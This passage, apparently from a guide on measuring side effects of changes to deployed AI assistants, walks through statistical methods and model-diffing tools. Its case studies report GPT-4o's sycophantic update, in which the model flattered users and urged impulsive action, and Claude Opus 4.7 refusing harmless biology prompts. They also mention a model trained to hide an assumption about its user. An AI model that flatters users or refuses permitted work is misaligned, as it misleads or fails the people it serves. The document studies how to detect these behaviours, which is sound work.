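A control chart needs less data than an interrupted time series but provides less information. It plots the weekly rate against two limits, and a point outside them is a sign that something has changed. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the average, which a stable, normally distributed rate crosses by chance about once in 370 weeks.

The textbook limits for a percentage allow only for sampling error. With 100,000 graded medicine replies a week, they would lie just 0.13 points either side of 2.0%, and ordinary changes in traffic would set off constant alarms. It is better to base them on how much the rate actually moves. Two successive values from a stable series differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average, so three standard deviations equal $3/1.128 = 2.66$ times the average weekly movement. If the rate typically moves by 0.15 points from one week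 to the next, the limits are

$$2.0 \pm 2.66\times0.15 \approx 1.6\% \text{ and } 2.4\%.$$

A fall to 1.2% in the week of release would be a clear signal, but a fall to 1.7% would not. A smaller effect that lasts can still show up as a run of weeks on one side of the average. Eight weeks in a row below the average would happen by chance in only about one of every 256 sets of eight weeks.

These calculations assume that the rate was stable before the change and that one week doesn't influence the next. The operator can check both by plotting the earlier weeks. If the rate drifts or already crosses the limits, the operator should model the trend instead. Even a valid signal doesn't identify the cause, so a control chart is most useful for noticing changes that nobody announced.

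### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a legal deadline applies in only one country, and the operator adds the dosing line there but not in a comparable market.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market with the new line | 2.0% | 1.2% | −0.8 points |
| Comparable market without it | 2.0% | 1.7% | −0.3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.5 points |

Something other than the line lowered the rate by 0.3 points in the comparable market. If it did the same in the market with the line, the line lowered the rate by only 0.5 points, not 0.8. That only just meets the plan's half-point minimum.

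Subtracting a second market's change makes the estimate less precise. If the operator grades 15,000 replies in each market in each period, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points, compared with 0.3 for a before-and-after comparison in one market.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two markets would have moved by the same amount if neither had got the line. The operator can test this by calculating the same difference for pairs of earlier periods, when neither market had the line and the result should be zero. If these false effects are often as large as 0.4 points, an estimate of 0.5 is weak evidence. Small false effects in earlier periods don't rule out a local event in the week of release, such as a drug recall in one country, so a second comparison market is worth having.

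"The same amount" can also mean either the same number of percentage points or the same proportion. Suppose the comparable market had started at 4.0% and fallen to 3.4%. Subtracting the same 0.6 points from 2.0% gives a predicted rate of 1.4%, so the line's effect would be 0.2 points. Applying the same 15% fall gives a predicted rate of 1.7%, so the effect would be 0.5 points. The operator should pick a market with a similar starting rate, where the two calculations nearly agree, or choose between them before seeing the results.

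### What observational studies of companion chatbots found

When a change reaches everyone, no market is left for comparison, but researchers can instead compare the periods before and after it. In response to the Italian order, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play worldwide. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, comparing those from before and after February 3, the date of the order. Before the order, Replika's forums had about as many positive posts a day as negative ones. Afterwards, they had 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day, and the negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points.

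To check whether the change was seasonal, De Freitas and colleagues looked at the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share fell by 1 point, giving a difference-in-differences of 12 points. They also looked at another Replika update in June 2023, after which the share fell by 4 points, giving a difference of 15 points. These comparisons make it unlikely that the season or a general dislike of updates caused the reaction. They can't separate the effect of removing role-play from that of the regulator's order, because the before-and-after comparison includes both.

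The number of posts a day also quadrupled, from 93 to 374. Many of the later posts may have come from people who had nothing to complain about before, so the negative share partly reflects who was posting. The labels are imperfect too. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. Posts classified as joyful increased after the update partly because some were ironic. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this study can't establish causation, and followed it with an experiment based on a hypothetical scenario.

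*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) applied an interrupted time series to 19 changes to AI companions, including restrictions, new models and shutdowns. It used about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. The model included daily measures from forums about films, mental health and the Alexa voice assistant, so that a general rise in anxious language wouldn't count as an effect of the changes. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% immediately after a change, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of stress then fell by about 0.4% a day. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, but the 95% interval includes zero.

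These averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update, because Do and colleagues included a change only if they could document a negative reaction from users, except for shutdowns and complete losses of access. They also list other changes in the same period, gradual rollouts and uncertain start dates as limitations. Their most useful result for an operator is that loneliness rose more when the company offered nothing to ease the transition, such as an export of past conversations or temporary access to the old version. But with only 19 events, few of which included such help, other differences between the companies could explain the pattern.

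Both studies measure public distress. They can't show whether a restriction achieved its purpose, such as keeping sexual content away from minors, because that requires the operator's own logs.

### Asking the same questions on a schedule

An operator, or an outsider without access to logs, can avoid the effect of changes in traffic by repeating a fixed set of prompts. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept the same name, but its refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%, while its rates on related topics stayed fairly steady.

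The prompts were identical, so the mix of questions can't explain the rise. But each topic has only about ten pages, so the rise may amount to four extra refusals. Dai and colleagues suggest that it could reflect the Israel–Gaza conflict. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may have become less willing to repeat long passages. About 70% of its refusals in the study cited length.

Dai and colleagues checked a later spike in refusals about abortion more thoroughly, by running four prompts 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the scheduled runs. If the refusal rate for that page had always been 75%, the chance of even three runs without a refusal would have been less than 2%, so the model's behaviour had probably changed.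 They could have measured the size of the change if they had also run the prompts 100 times before the spike.

Sending identical prompts repeatedly to named versions of a model also allows a clear comparison between them. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered and answered none that 4.6 had usually refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 23 would go the same way only about once in four million tries. Twenty-one of the 23 prompts were harmless, and version 4.7 was no better at detecting harmful requests.

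### The Claude Code case

Claude Code's difficulties in March and April 2026 combined most of these problems. Anthropic had introduced Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to high. It then lowered the default effort, released the memory change with its bug, and added the length limits, and each change was live at a different time.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Memory bug | Length limits |
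|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Live | | |
| March 26–April 6 | Live | Live | |
| April 7–9 | | Live | |
| April 10–15 | | | |
| April 16–19 | | | Live |

The lower effort and the memory bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The length limits affected those models and the new Opus 4.7. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. A user's experience therefore depended on the date, the model and their working habits. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the complaints in its staff's own use or in its evaluations.

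The effort setting was the easiest of the three to identify, because Anthropic had announced it in the product. When users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added notices and a selector so they could raise the effort themselves. Most users kept the default. They may have been satisfied with it or never thought about it, and usage figures can't show which. Anthropic relied on user feedback and reversed the change on April 7.

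The memory bug took more than a week to find and confirm. It had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments hampered the search. One was an internal test of how the server queued messages, and the other was a change to how the product displayed the model's thinking. The display change hid the bug even from staff testing the customer builds. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored work between requests, and Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

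Anthropic tested the length limits internally for weeks and found no problem, then found the 3% drop when it ran tests with lines removed. The drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but on only one of a broader set of evaluations. One result among several is weak evidence. If an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks, two sets of 500 independent attempts will differ by at least three percentage points about a third of the time, even if nothing has changed. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts or evaluations it ran. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared on both models. Removing the line was also easy, so it was sensible to do so at once, even if the size of the loss remains uncertain.

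Stella Laurenzo, working outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, and that it reasoned less deeply. Her findings fit Anthropic's account, but such logs aren't enough to estimate how much each of the three causes contributed to the decline without a record of which sessions each one affected.

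InfoQ also reports a user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn them. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the 25-word and 100-word limits, so Anthropic may have removed one line and left others with a similar purpose.

Anthropic said that more of its staff will use the public build and that it will test every prompt change broadly, limit model-specific changes, and add a waiting period and gradual rollout for risky changes. It will also keep testing the prompt with individual lines removed, and new tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit. In a later test, Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when it had all the relevant code, though Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic will give its code-review tool access to more repositories. It will explain product decisions through a dedicated account on X and threads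 on GitHub.

The broader evaluations address the failure that allowed the length limits to be released. Wider use of the public build might not have exposed the memory bug, because the display experiment hid it there too. None of the remedies commits Anthropic to spacing out changes or to keeping a random group of users on the old version, which would have helped most to separate the three effects. A gradual rollout could provide such a group if Anthropic chooses the users at random.

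### Separating overlapping changes

The operator should keep a **change log** that shows everything that was live when the assistant wrote any past reply. The log must record the start and end time of each change, the users and models affected, and the share of traffic at each stage. It must also cover experiments, updates by the model's provider and revisions of the grader. In the Claude Code case, it would have needed to include the two experiments on message queues and display, which nobody would have classed as changes to the model's behaviour.

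With such a log, the operator can compare slices affected by different changes. The memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle, while the lower effort setting applied to both idle and uninterrupted sessions. Anthropic could in principle have estimated the bug's effect by comparing how quality changed after March 26 in the two kinds of session, since the effect of the lower effort setting would largely have cancelled out. This comparison would have assumed that quality in the two kinds of session normally rises and falls together, which Anthropic could have tested on data from the weeks before March 26. Opus 4.7 had no such earlier data because the length limits arrived on the day it launched.

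If two changes start on the same day, their start dates can't be used to tell their effects apart. For the medicine assistant, a gap of two full weeks between changes would match the measurement period in the plan. A team that releases something every day can't wait that long each time, but it can space out the changes likely to affect the same metric. It can also start them in different places. For example, the dosing line could start in France and a new referral message in Spain, with each country getting the other change two weeks later. For those two weeks, each change is live in only one of the two countries. The operator should release an urgent safety fix immediately, record the time, and postpone less important changes instead.

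**Removal tests.** Taking out one line at a time, as Anthropic did, measures what each line adds while all the others remain. This can understate lines that do the same job. Suppose the medicine assistant's prompt contains both the dosing line and an older instruction to refer questions about amounts to a pharmacist, and the operator replays the same questions with four versions of the prompt:

| Lines in the prompt | Replies with dosing advice |
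|---|---|
| Both | 1.0% |
| Dosing line only | 1.1% |
| Referral line only | 1.1% |
| Neither | 2.0% |

Removing either line alone raises the rate by only 0.1 points, so each looks nearly useless, but removing both raises it by 1 point. An operator that tested the lines separately and then deleted both would undo the whole improvement. Testing every combination of $k$ lines takes $2^k$ versions, which is 1,024 for ten lines, so the operator has to pick out the lines that share a purpose and test those together. Anthropic says that the length limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

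**Replaying the old version on new traffic.** An operator that has kept the old prompt, settings and model can measure what the rate would have been without the change by running the old version on questions that arrived after the release. For example, if 2.0% of replies gave dosing advice before a line was added to the prompt, 1.2% do now, and the old version gives it in 1.7% of replies to this week's questions, then different questions account for 0.3 percentage points of the fall and the added line for 0.5.

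The operator should use the first message of each conversation where it can, because later ones already reflect how users reacted to the new rule. It should also check the replayed rate against the live rate, as it would before a release. If the new version gives dosing advice in 0.9% of replayed replies and 1.2% of live ones, the replay probably underestimates the old version's rate too.

A replay estimate and a comparison with another market depend on different assumptions, so if both give 1.7% for the old version's rate, the half-point effect is far more credible than it would be with only one of them. If the replay gives 1.9% instead, the other market's rate may have fallen for a local reason, and the operator should look for one before subtracting 0.3 points.

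## Finding side effects that no metric was written for

The methods described so far measure behaviours that someone thought of in advance. A policy change can also alter a behaviour nobody was tracking, and then every planned measurement can look good while the system gets worse. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

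The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

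The offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Although its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, that work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was also biased in the model's favour. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage, and flattery can improve all of these. A larger test would have reduced the margin of error but not the bias. The update had also added the thumbs ratings as a reward in training, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the signal that had helped to distort it.

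Testing each change separately didn't help either, because the harm seems to have come from the changes combined. OpenAI's early assessment was that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main reward takes 3 points off a flattering reply, and each of three new signals adds 1.2. Flattery still loses 1.8 points with any one of the new signals, but it gains 0.6 with all three, so training starts to encourage it. A combined release therefore needs its own search for side effects, even if each change has passed its own tests.

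Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over these hands-on checks.

That judgement has the benefit of hindsight. The testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they feel that way about most updates, their unease is weak evidence. But it would have taken little work to collect the replies that bothered them, work out what those replies had in common and measure it in both versions. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block a launch on qualitative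 evidence even when the A/B results look good.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a successful investigation of a much less harmful side effect. OpenAI's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. "Goblin" was still uncommon enough that nobody was especially alarmed.

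With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of "goblin", and OpenAI looked at where they came from. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions, so on average a Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many as any other reply. If the increase had come from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

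An obvious possible cause was the Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI also examined training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

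OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks the habit then grew because the model's own outputs, including those that mentioned goblins, became examples for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

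To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training, an investigator has to vary one while keeping the other fixed. The numbers below are invented but fit the pattern OpenAI reports.

| "Goblin" mentions per million replies | Without the Nerdy prompt | With the Nerdy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 10 | 800 |
| After the training | 30 | 2,400 |

The prompt multiplies the rate by 80 in both rows, and the training triples it in both columns. If 2.5% of replies use the prompt, they account for about two thirds of all mentions both before and after the training. The 66.7% figure was therefore a good clue to where the habit was concentrated, but it couldn't show whether training had made the habit worse.

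The table also shows that removing the prompt after the training cuts the overall rate from about 89 to 30 per million, which is still three times the rate of the untrained model without the prompt. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

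OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, where staff had noticed the goblins immediately, it added an instruction to suppress them. An operator that rents its model can usually only add an instruction. The evidence that the reward was the original cause is strong but circumstantial, because OpenAI reports no training run that removed only the reward.

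### Scanning slices and word frequencies

OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because a researcher had happened to notice some. An operator can search more systematically by comparing the old and new versions on many measures in many slices. The measures can be simple, such as the length of a reply or whether it contains a table or a refusal phrase. The slices can be topics, languages, products, or early and late turns of a conversation.

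A search this wide will produce false alarms. If the medicine operator tests 200 slices at the 5% level and the dosing line has changed nothing in any of them, about 10 will still show a significant difference. The false-discovery method that LinkedIn uses removes most of these.

The operator should then retest every alarm that survives the correction on replies that were not in the scan. Even without the correction, if the operator retested all 10 false alarms on the following week's replies, an average of only 0.5 would survive. The new replies also give a better estimate of the size of a real effect, because chance tends to exaggerate the differences in the slices that stand out in a scan.

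Correcting for 200 comparisons makes real harm harder to find. In an earlier example, the new line raised wrong refusals on questions about children from 3% to 13%. Detecting a jump that large in one slice chosen beforehand takes about 110 graded questions per version. If the slice is one of 200 being tested, and the 5% significance level is divided by 200, it takes about 290. The plan's 15,000 graded replies, spread evenly, would provide only 75 per slice. The operator should therefore name in the plan the slices it worries about most and test them separately, then scan the rest with measures that don't need a grader.

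Word counts are one such measure. During two weeks at the 10% stage, the new version writes 400,000 replies on all topics. If a word appears in one reply in 10,000 and then rises by 175%, as "goblin" did, the counts would be about 40 and 110 in 400,000 replies from each version. That gap is 5.7 standard errors, which exceeds the threshold of about 4.9 that a simple correction requires when scanning 50,000 words. In 20,000 replies, the counts would be 2 and 5 or 6, too few to distinguish the rise from chance. Counting the users who received the word is safer than counting its occurrences, because one long fantasy story can use "goblin" forty times.

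A word scan treats "troll" and "ogre" as unrelated, so it can miss a habit spread over many words. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that counts concepts instead. It feeds each reply to a separate reader model and breaks that model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. It then compares how often each feature appears in the two sets of replies. Another model summarises the largest differences, and a judge checks them against the replies.

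In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given about 2,000 programming tasks, with and without a system prompt stating only that the model was being evaluated. With the prompt, structured thinking appeared in 19% more of the replies and formal definitions in an academic tone in 18% more. Even a sentence that contains no instruction can therefore have side effects on style.

Searching for differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as the scan. However, the scan can only find concepts in its dictionary. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary with 65,536 features but only 61,521 labels, and they suggest the gap may exist because the company that built it had removed many harmful features. An operator looking for harmful side effects should check for gaps like this before trusting a scan that finds none.

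### Asking a model to propose the differences

A language model can also read old and new replies side by side and describe how they differ. Its descriptions will sound plausible whether or not they are true, so testing them is the important step.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group prompts by topic, reserve some in each group for testing, and collect replies from both versions. For each group, a model reads about 20 pairs of replies to the other prompts and proposes one difference between the versions. A judging model then reads the proposal and single replies to the reserved prompts, without being told which version wrote them, and scores how well each reply fits the description of one version or the other. The proposal counts as validated if the scores separate the two versions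 better than chance, after a correction for the number of proposals.

They applied this to three changes to small open models. The first trained a model to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1. For the second, they edited ten facts directly in a model's weights. The third, from an earlier project, trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many proposals survived, averaged over three runs.

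| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 proposals) | Sentence completions about people and groups (50) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to reason | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Across the three sets of prompts, about 73% of proposals survived for the reasoning model, 46% for the edited model and 5% for the model made to forget Harry Potter. For that last model, no proposals survived on the 135 personality groups. This is reassuring, because a method that invented differences would have validated some there too. It also shows how much the results depend on the prompts. Someone who used only the personality groups would have concluded that the forgetting had no side effects, but the completions showed that the model left blanks or got facts wrong slightly more often.

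The edited model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other things, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that compared its "yes" and "no" answers to the personality statements had shown almost no change.

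Validation tests only whether a proposal helps the judge tell the versions apart, so a proposal with one correct clause and two wrong ones can pass. The operator should split each surviving proposal into single claims and measure them separately. Pope and colleagues also planted known personality changes in a model. Nearly every proposal passed, but only about 65% described the planted change. The others tended to describe a related but vaguer trait.

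For the dosing rule, the operator already has suitable pairs from its replay. Pope and colleagues report a cost of about 9 cents per proposal, so 200 topics would cost about $18. Most proposals about medicine replies would probably be that the new version refers people to pharmacists, which the operator already knows. To avoid this, the operator could leave out questions that ask for a dose, or spend most of the budget on conversations unrelated to medicines.

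*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the concept scan. The two were about equally accurate, but the language model described behaviour, while the scan identified details such as the characters that form a table. Both found an undocumented increase in tables between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. By Kempf and colleagues' count, the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

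Both methods also failed on a model that an earlier project had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. They detected shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption itself. Comparing outputs can only reveal behaviour that the prompts bring out, and the assumption never surfaced in the replies to 1,000 ordinary chat prompts.

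An agent that writes its own prompts might be better at finding these side effects. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that questions two models, forms a theory about how they differ and tests it with further prompts. The agent found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference.

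But the agent also missed the assumption about gender. In tests with planted behaviours, it was generally better at finding what had changed than at finding when the change occurred. An operator could use the agent to discover a new behaviour, then a slice scan to find which users get it.

### Clustering conversations

Live conversations contain requests that nobody would think to test, but reading them invades users' privacy. Clio, a system that Anthropic built, lets a model do the reading and shows analysts only summaries of groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

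1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
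5. Another check removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can sort or colour by measures such as the share of refusals.

In a test on about 19,500 invented conversations whose topics were known, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected behaviour around launches and major events, and to find kinds of conversation in which its safety classifiers trigger too often or too rarely.

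During a staged rollout, the medicine operator could cluster conversations from the old and new versions together, then look for groups where an unusual share of conversations come from the new version. Suppose traffic is split evenly, but 60% of the conversations in a group titled "Users ask how to measure liquid medicine for a child" come from the new version. Those users may be asking repeatedly because they don't get an answer. The operator should test such a group on fresh conversations, as it would a slice.

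The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare problems. If the assistant withheld emergency advice in three conversations, they would either be left out of the results or end up in a larger group about overdoses, where the summary might not mention them. Clustering can find common problems that nobody expected, but it is unsuitable for finding rare and dangerous ones.

The protections may also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that layers of this kind can leak private information, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers and reported that independent auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider their kind of attack. They point to Urania, a similar system with formal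 privacy guarantees. For health conversations, the operator should at least restrict who can see the summaries.

### Comparing models from the inside

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can look for differences that haven't yet appeared in any reply. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) feeds the same text to two models and trains a third network to describe the activity of both with one dictionary of features. It reserves part of the dictionary for features that only one model may use, because training without this reserved part tends to make every feature shared.

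To check what a feature does, researchers strengthen or weaken it while the model writes. For instance, weakening one feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. This kind of test is better evidence than a feature's label because it shows that the feature affects behaviour.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that one comparison can produce thousands of features unique to a model, of which only a small fraction may matter. In tests on artificial data, the reserved dictionary found more of the true differences than an ordinary one but generally raised more false alarms. The results were fairly consistent across training runs. The Qwen feature appeared in all five runs, and a feature for claims of American superiority in Meta's Llama appeared in four of five.

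Anthropic suggests that such a tool could possibly have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic had not yet tried the method on frontier models when it made the suggestion in March 2026. The tool might also have missed the problem, because the older version of GPT-4o presumably had some tendency to flatter too, and a dictionary built to find features that only one model has may not show that a shared feature has become stronger.

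*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing dictionaries of this kind aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes left by narrow training. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, however, compares features on general text and reports predicting the side effects of fine-tuning and unlearning with 95% accuracy in the best case.

These methods are for developers that release a new model. They don't help much with the dosing rule, because a new system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and an operator that rents its model can't see the internal activity.

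### Complaints, staff reports and expert reading

In both of OpenAI's cases, people discovered the problem before it was measured. The same happened more recently with a model OpenAI had trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use exposed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access.

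An operator needs a routine for turning such reports into evidence. The first step is triage, in which someone records what each user saw, when, and on which version, then groups reports that describe the same behaviour even if users explain it differently. Complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led OpenAI to check for goblins, even though the users weren't complaining about them. The most severe reports should be handled first. One credible report of withheld emergency advice needs attention within the hour, while a complaint about tone can wait until there are others like it.

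The number of complaints usually means little, because a news story or a popular post can multiply it overnight. A staged rollout largely solves this, since the same news reaches both randomly assigned groups. Suppose 10% of users have the new dosing line and the operator receives 42 complaints about unhelpful answers in a week, 12 of them from those users. If the line made no difference, about 4 would come from that group, and chance would produce 12 or more only about once in 1,600 weeks. The new line therefore probably makes the problem of unhelpful answers worse, although the complaints don't show how common that problem is.

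To reproduce the fault, the operator takes the conversation up to the bad reply and runs it many times on both versions, because a single run proves little. If the fault appears in 20 of 50 runs on the new version and 3 of 50 on the old, the change very likely made it more common. If it appears equally often in both, the user has found an old fault. If it never appears, the report should stay open, as the Claude Code complaints illustrate. Fifty clean runs are compatible with a fault rate of up to 6%, and the user may have had a stored memory or been part of another experiment.

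Once the operator has reproduced a fault, they can build a metric for it by writing a yes-or-no question for a grader and measuring how often the fault appears in random replies from both versions. It helps to make the question broader than the complaint, since a metric for "goblin" alone would have missed replies that mentioned raccoons. The reported conversations can go into the regression set.

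Expert reading can find problems that users don't recognise, such as a confident but outdated warning about two medicines. It works better as a blind comparison than as general browsing. The operator could give a pharmacist 100 pairs of replies in random order and ask which reply in each pair is new and how they could tell. If the two versions were indistinguishable, the chance of getting 65 or more pairs right would be less than 1 in 500. The operator could then investigate the pharmacist's reasons. A high score doesn't mean that the new version is worse. For the dosing rule, the operator would have to leave out pairs in which only the old reply contains a dose, because the missing dose would identify the new one.

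Experts can't read enough replies to find rare faults. If a pharmacist reads 200 random replies and finds nothing wrong, the true fault rate could still be 1.5%. Williams and colleagues use a model to read far more replies, which is how their replay would have caught calculator hacking. Human readers are best used for judgements that a model makes badly and for replies that one of the other searches has flagged.

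### Effects that users like or that build up slowly

Complaints come from unhappy users, so they are a poor way to find a change that pleases users but harms them. A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant will rarely report it. If a later edit made the medicine assistant more reassuring about side effects, ratings might rise while some people ignored symptoms that needed a doctor. To catch this, the operator has to judge replies by something other than user approval, for example by asking pharmacists whether the reassurance was justified.

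Other side effects take time to appear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Most of the methods above compare single replies, and an A/B test often ends after a week or two, so neither can show how months of flattery affect someone's judgement.

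A behaviour can also grow too slowly for any one comparison to catch. If a habit becomes 20% more common with each release, it is about three times as common after six releases, although each release looks much like the one before. The goblins increased across several generations of models in roughly this way. The operator can catch such slow growth by keeping a fixed set of replies from an old version, perhaps a year old, and comparing each new release with those as well as with its predecessor.

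Effects on users are harder to measure. The dosing line will make the assistant refer people to a pharmacist more often, and after a few months they may stop reading the referral, even when they need it. Nobody would complain about this, and the replies would look as careful as they did in the first week. To check for this effect, the operator could ask users in the 90-day holdback group and users who have had the new line whether they contacted a pharmacist or doctor after the assistant gave them an urgent warning, and see whether those with the new line were less likely to have done so.

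## Deciding whether to keep, repair or reverse the change

After a few weeks of live use, the operator has estimates of how much the dosing line helped and how much it hurt. It then has to keep the line, repair it, reverse it or collect more data. If the release is going badly, the operator may have to decide before the planned test is complete. Either way, it should follow rules that it wrote before seeing the results.

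### Setting alarm levels

An alarm can miss a harmful change, or it can stop a harmless one. Let $p$ be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the change is harmful. If leaving a harmful change in place costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, carrying on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. If stopping a harmless change costs $C_{\text{false}}$, stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

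$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this formula to warnings of possible cyberattacks. If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should stop once harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, as it might be when the assistant withholds emergency advice, a 1% chance of harm is enough reason to stop. *Removable Defects* (2026), which credits the rule to work that Chow published in 1957, adds that the threshold has to change when the consequences of an error change. If hospital wards begin to use the medicine assistant, its operator should stop on weaker evidence than before, even though the model and the metrics are the same.

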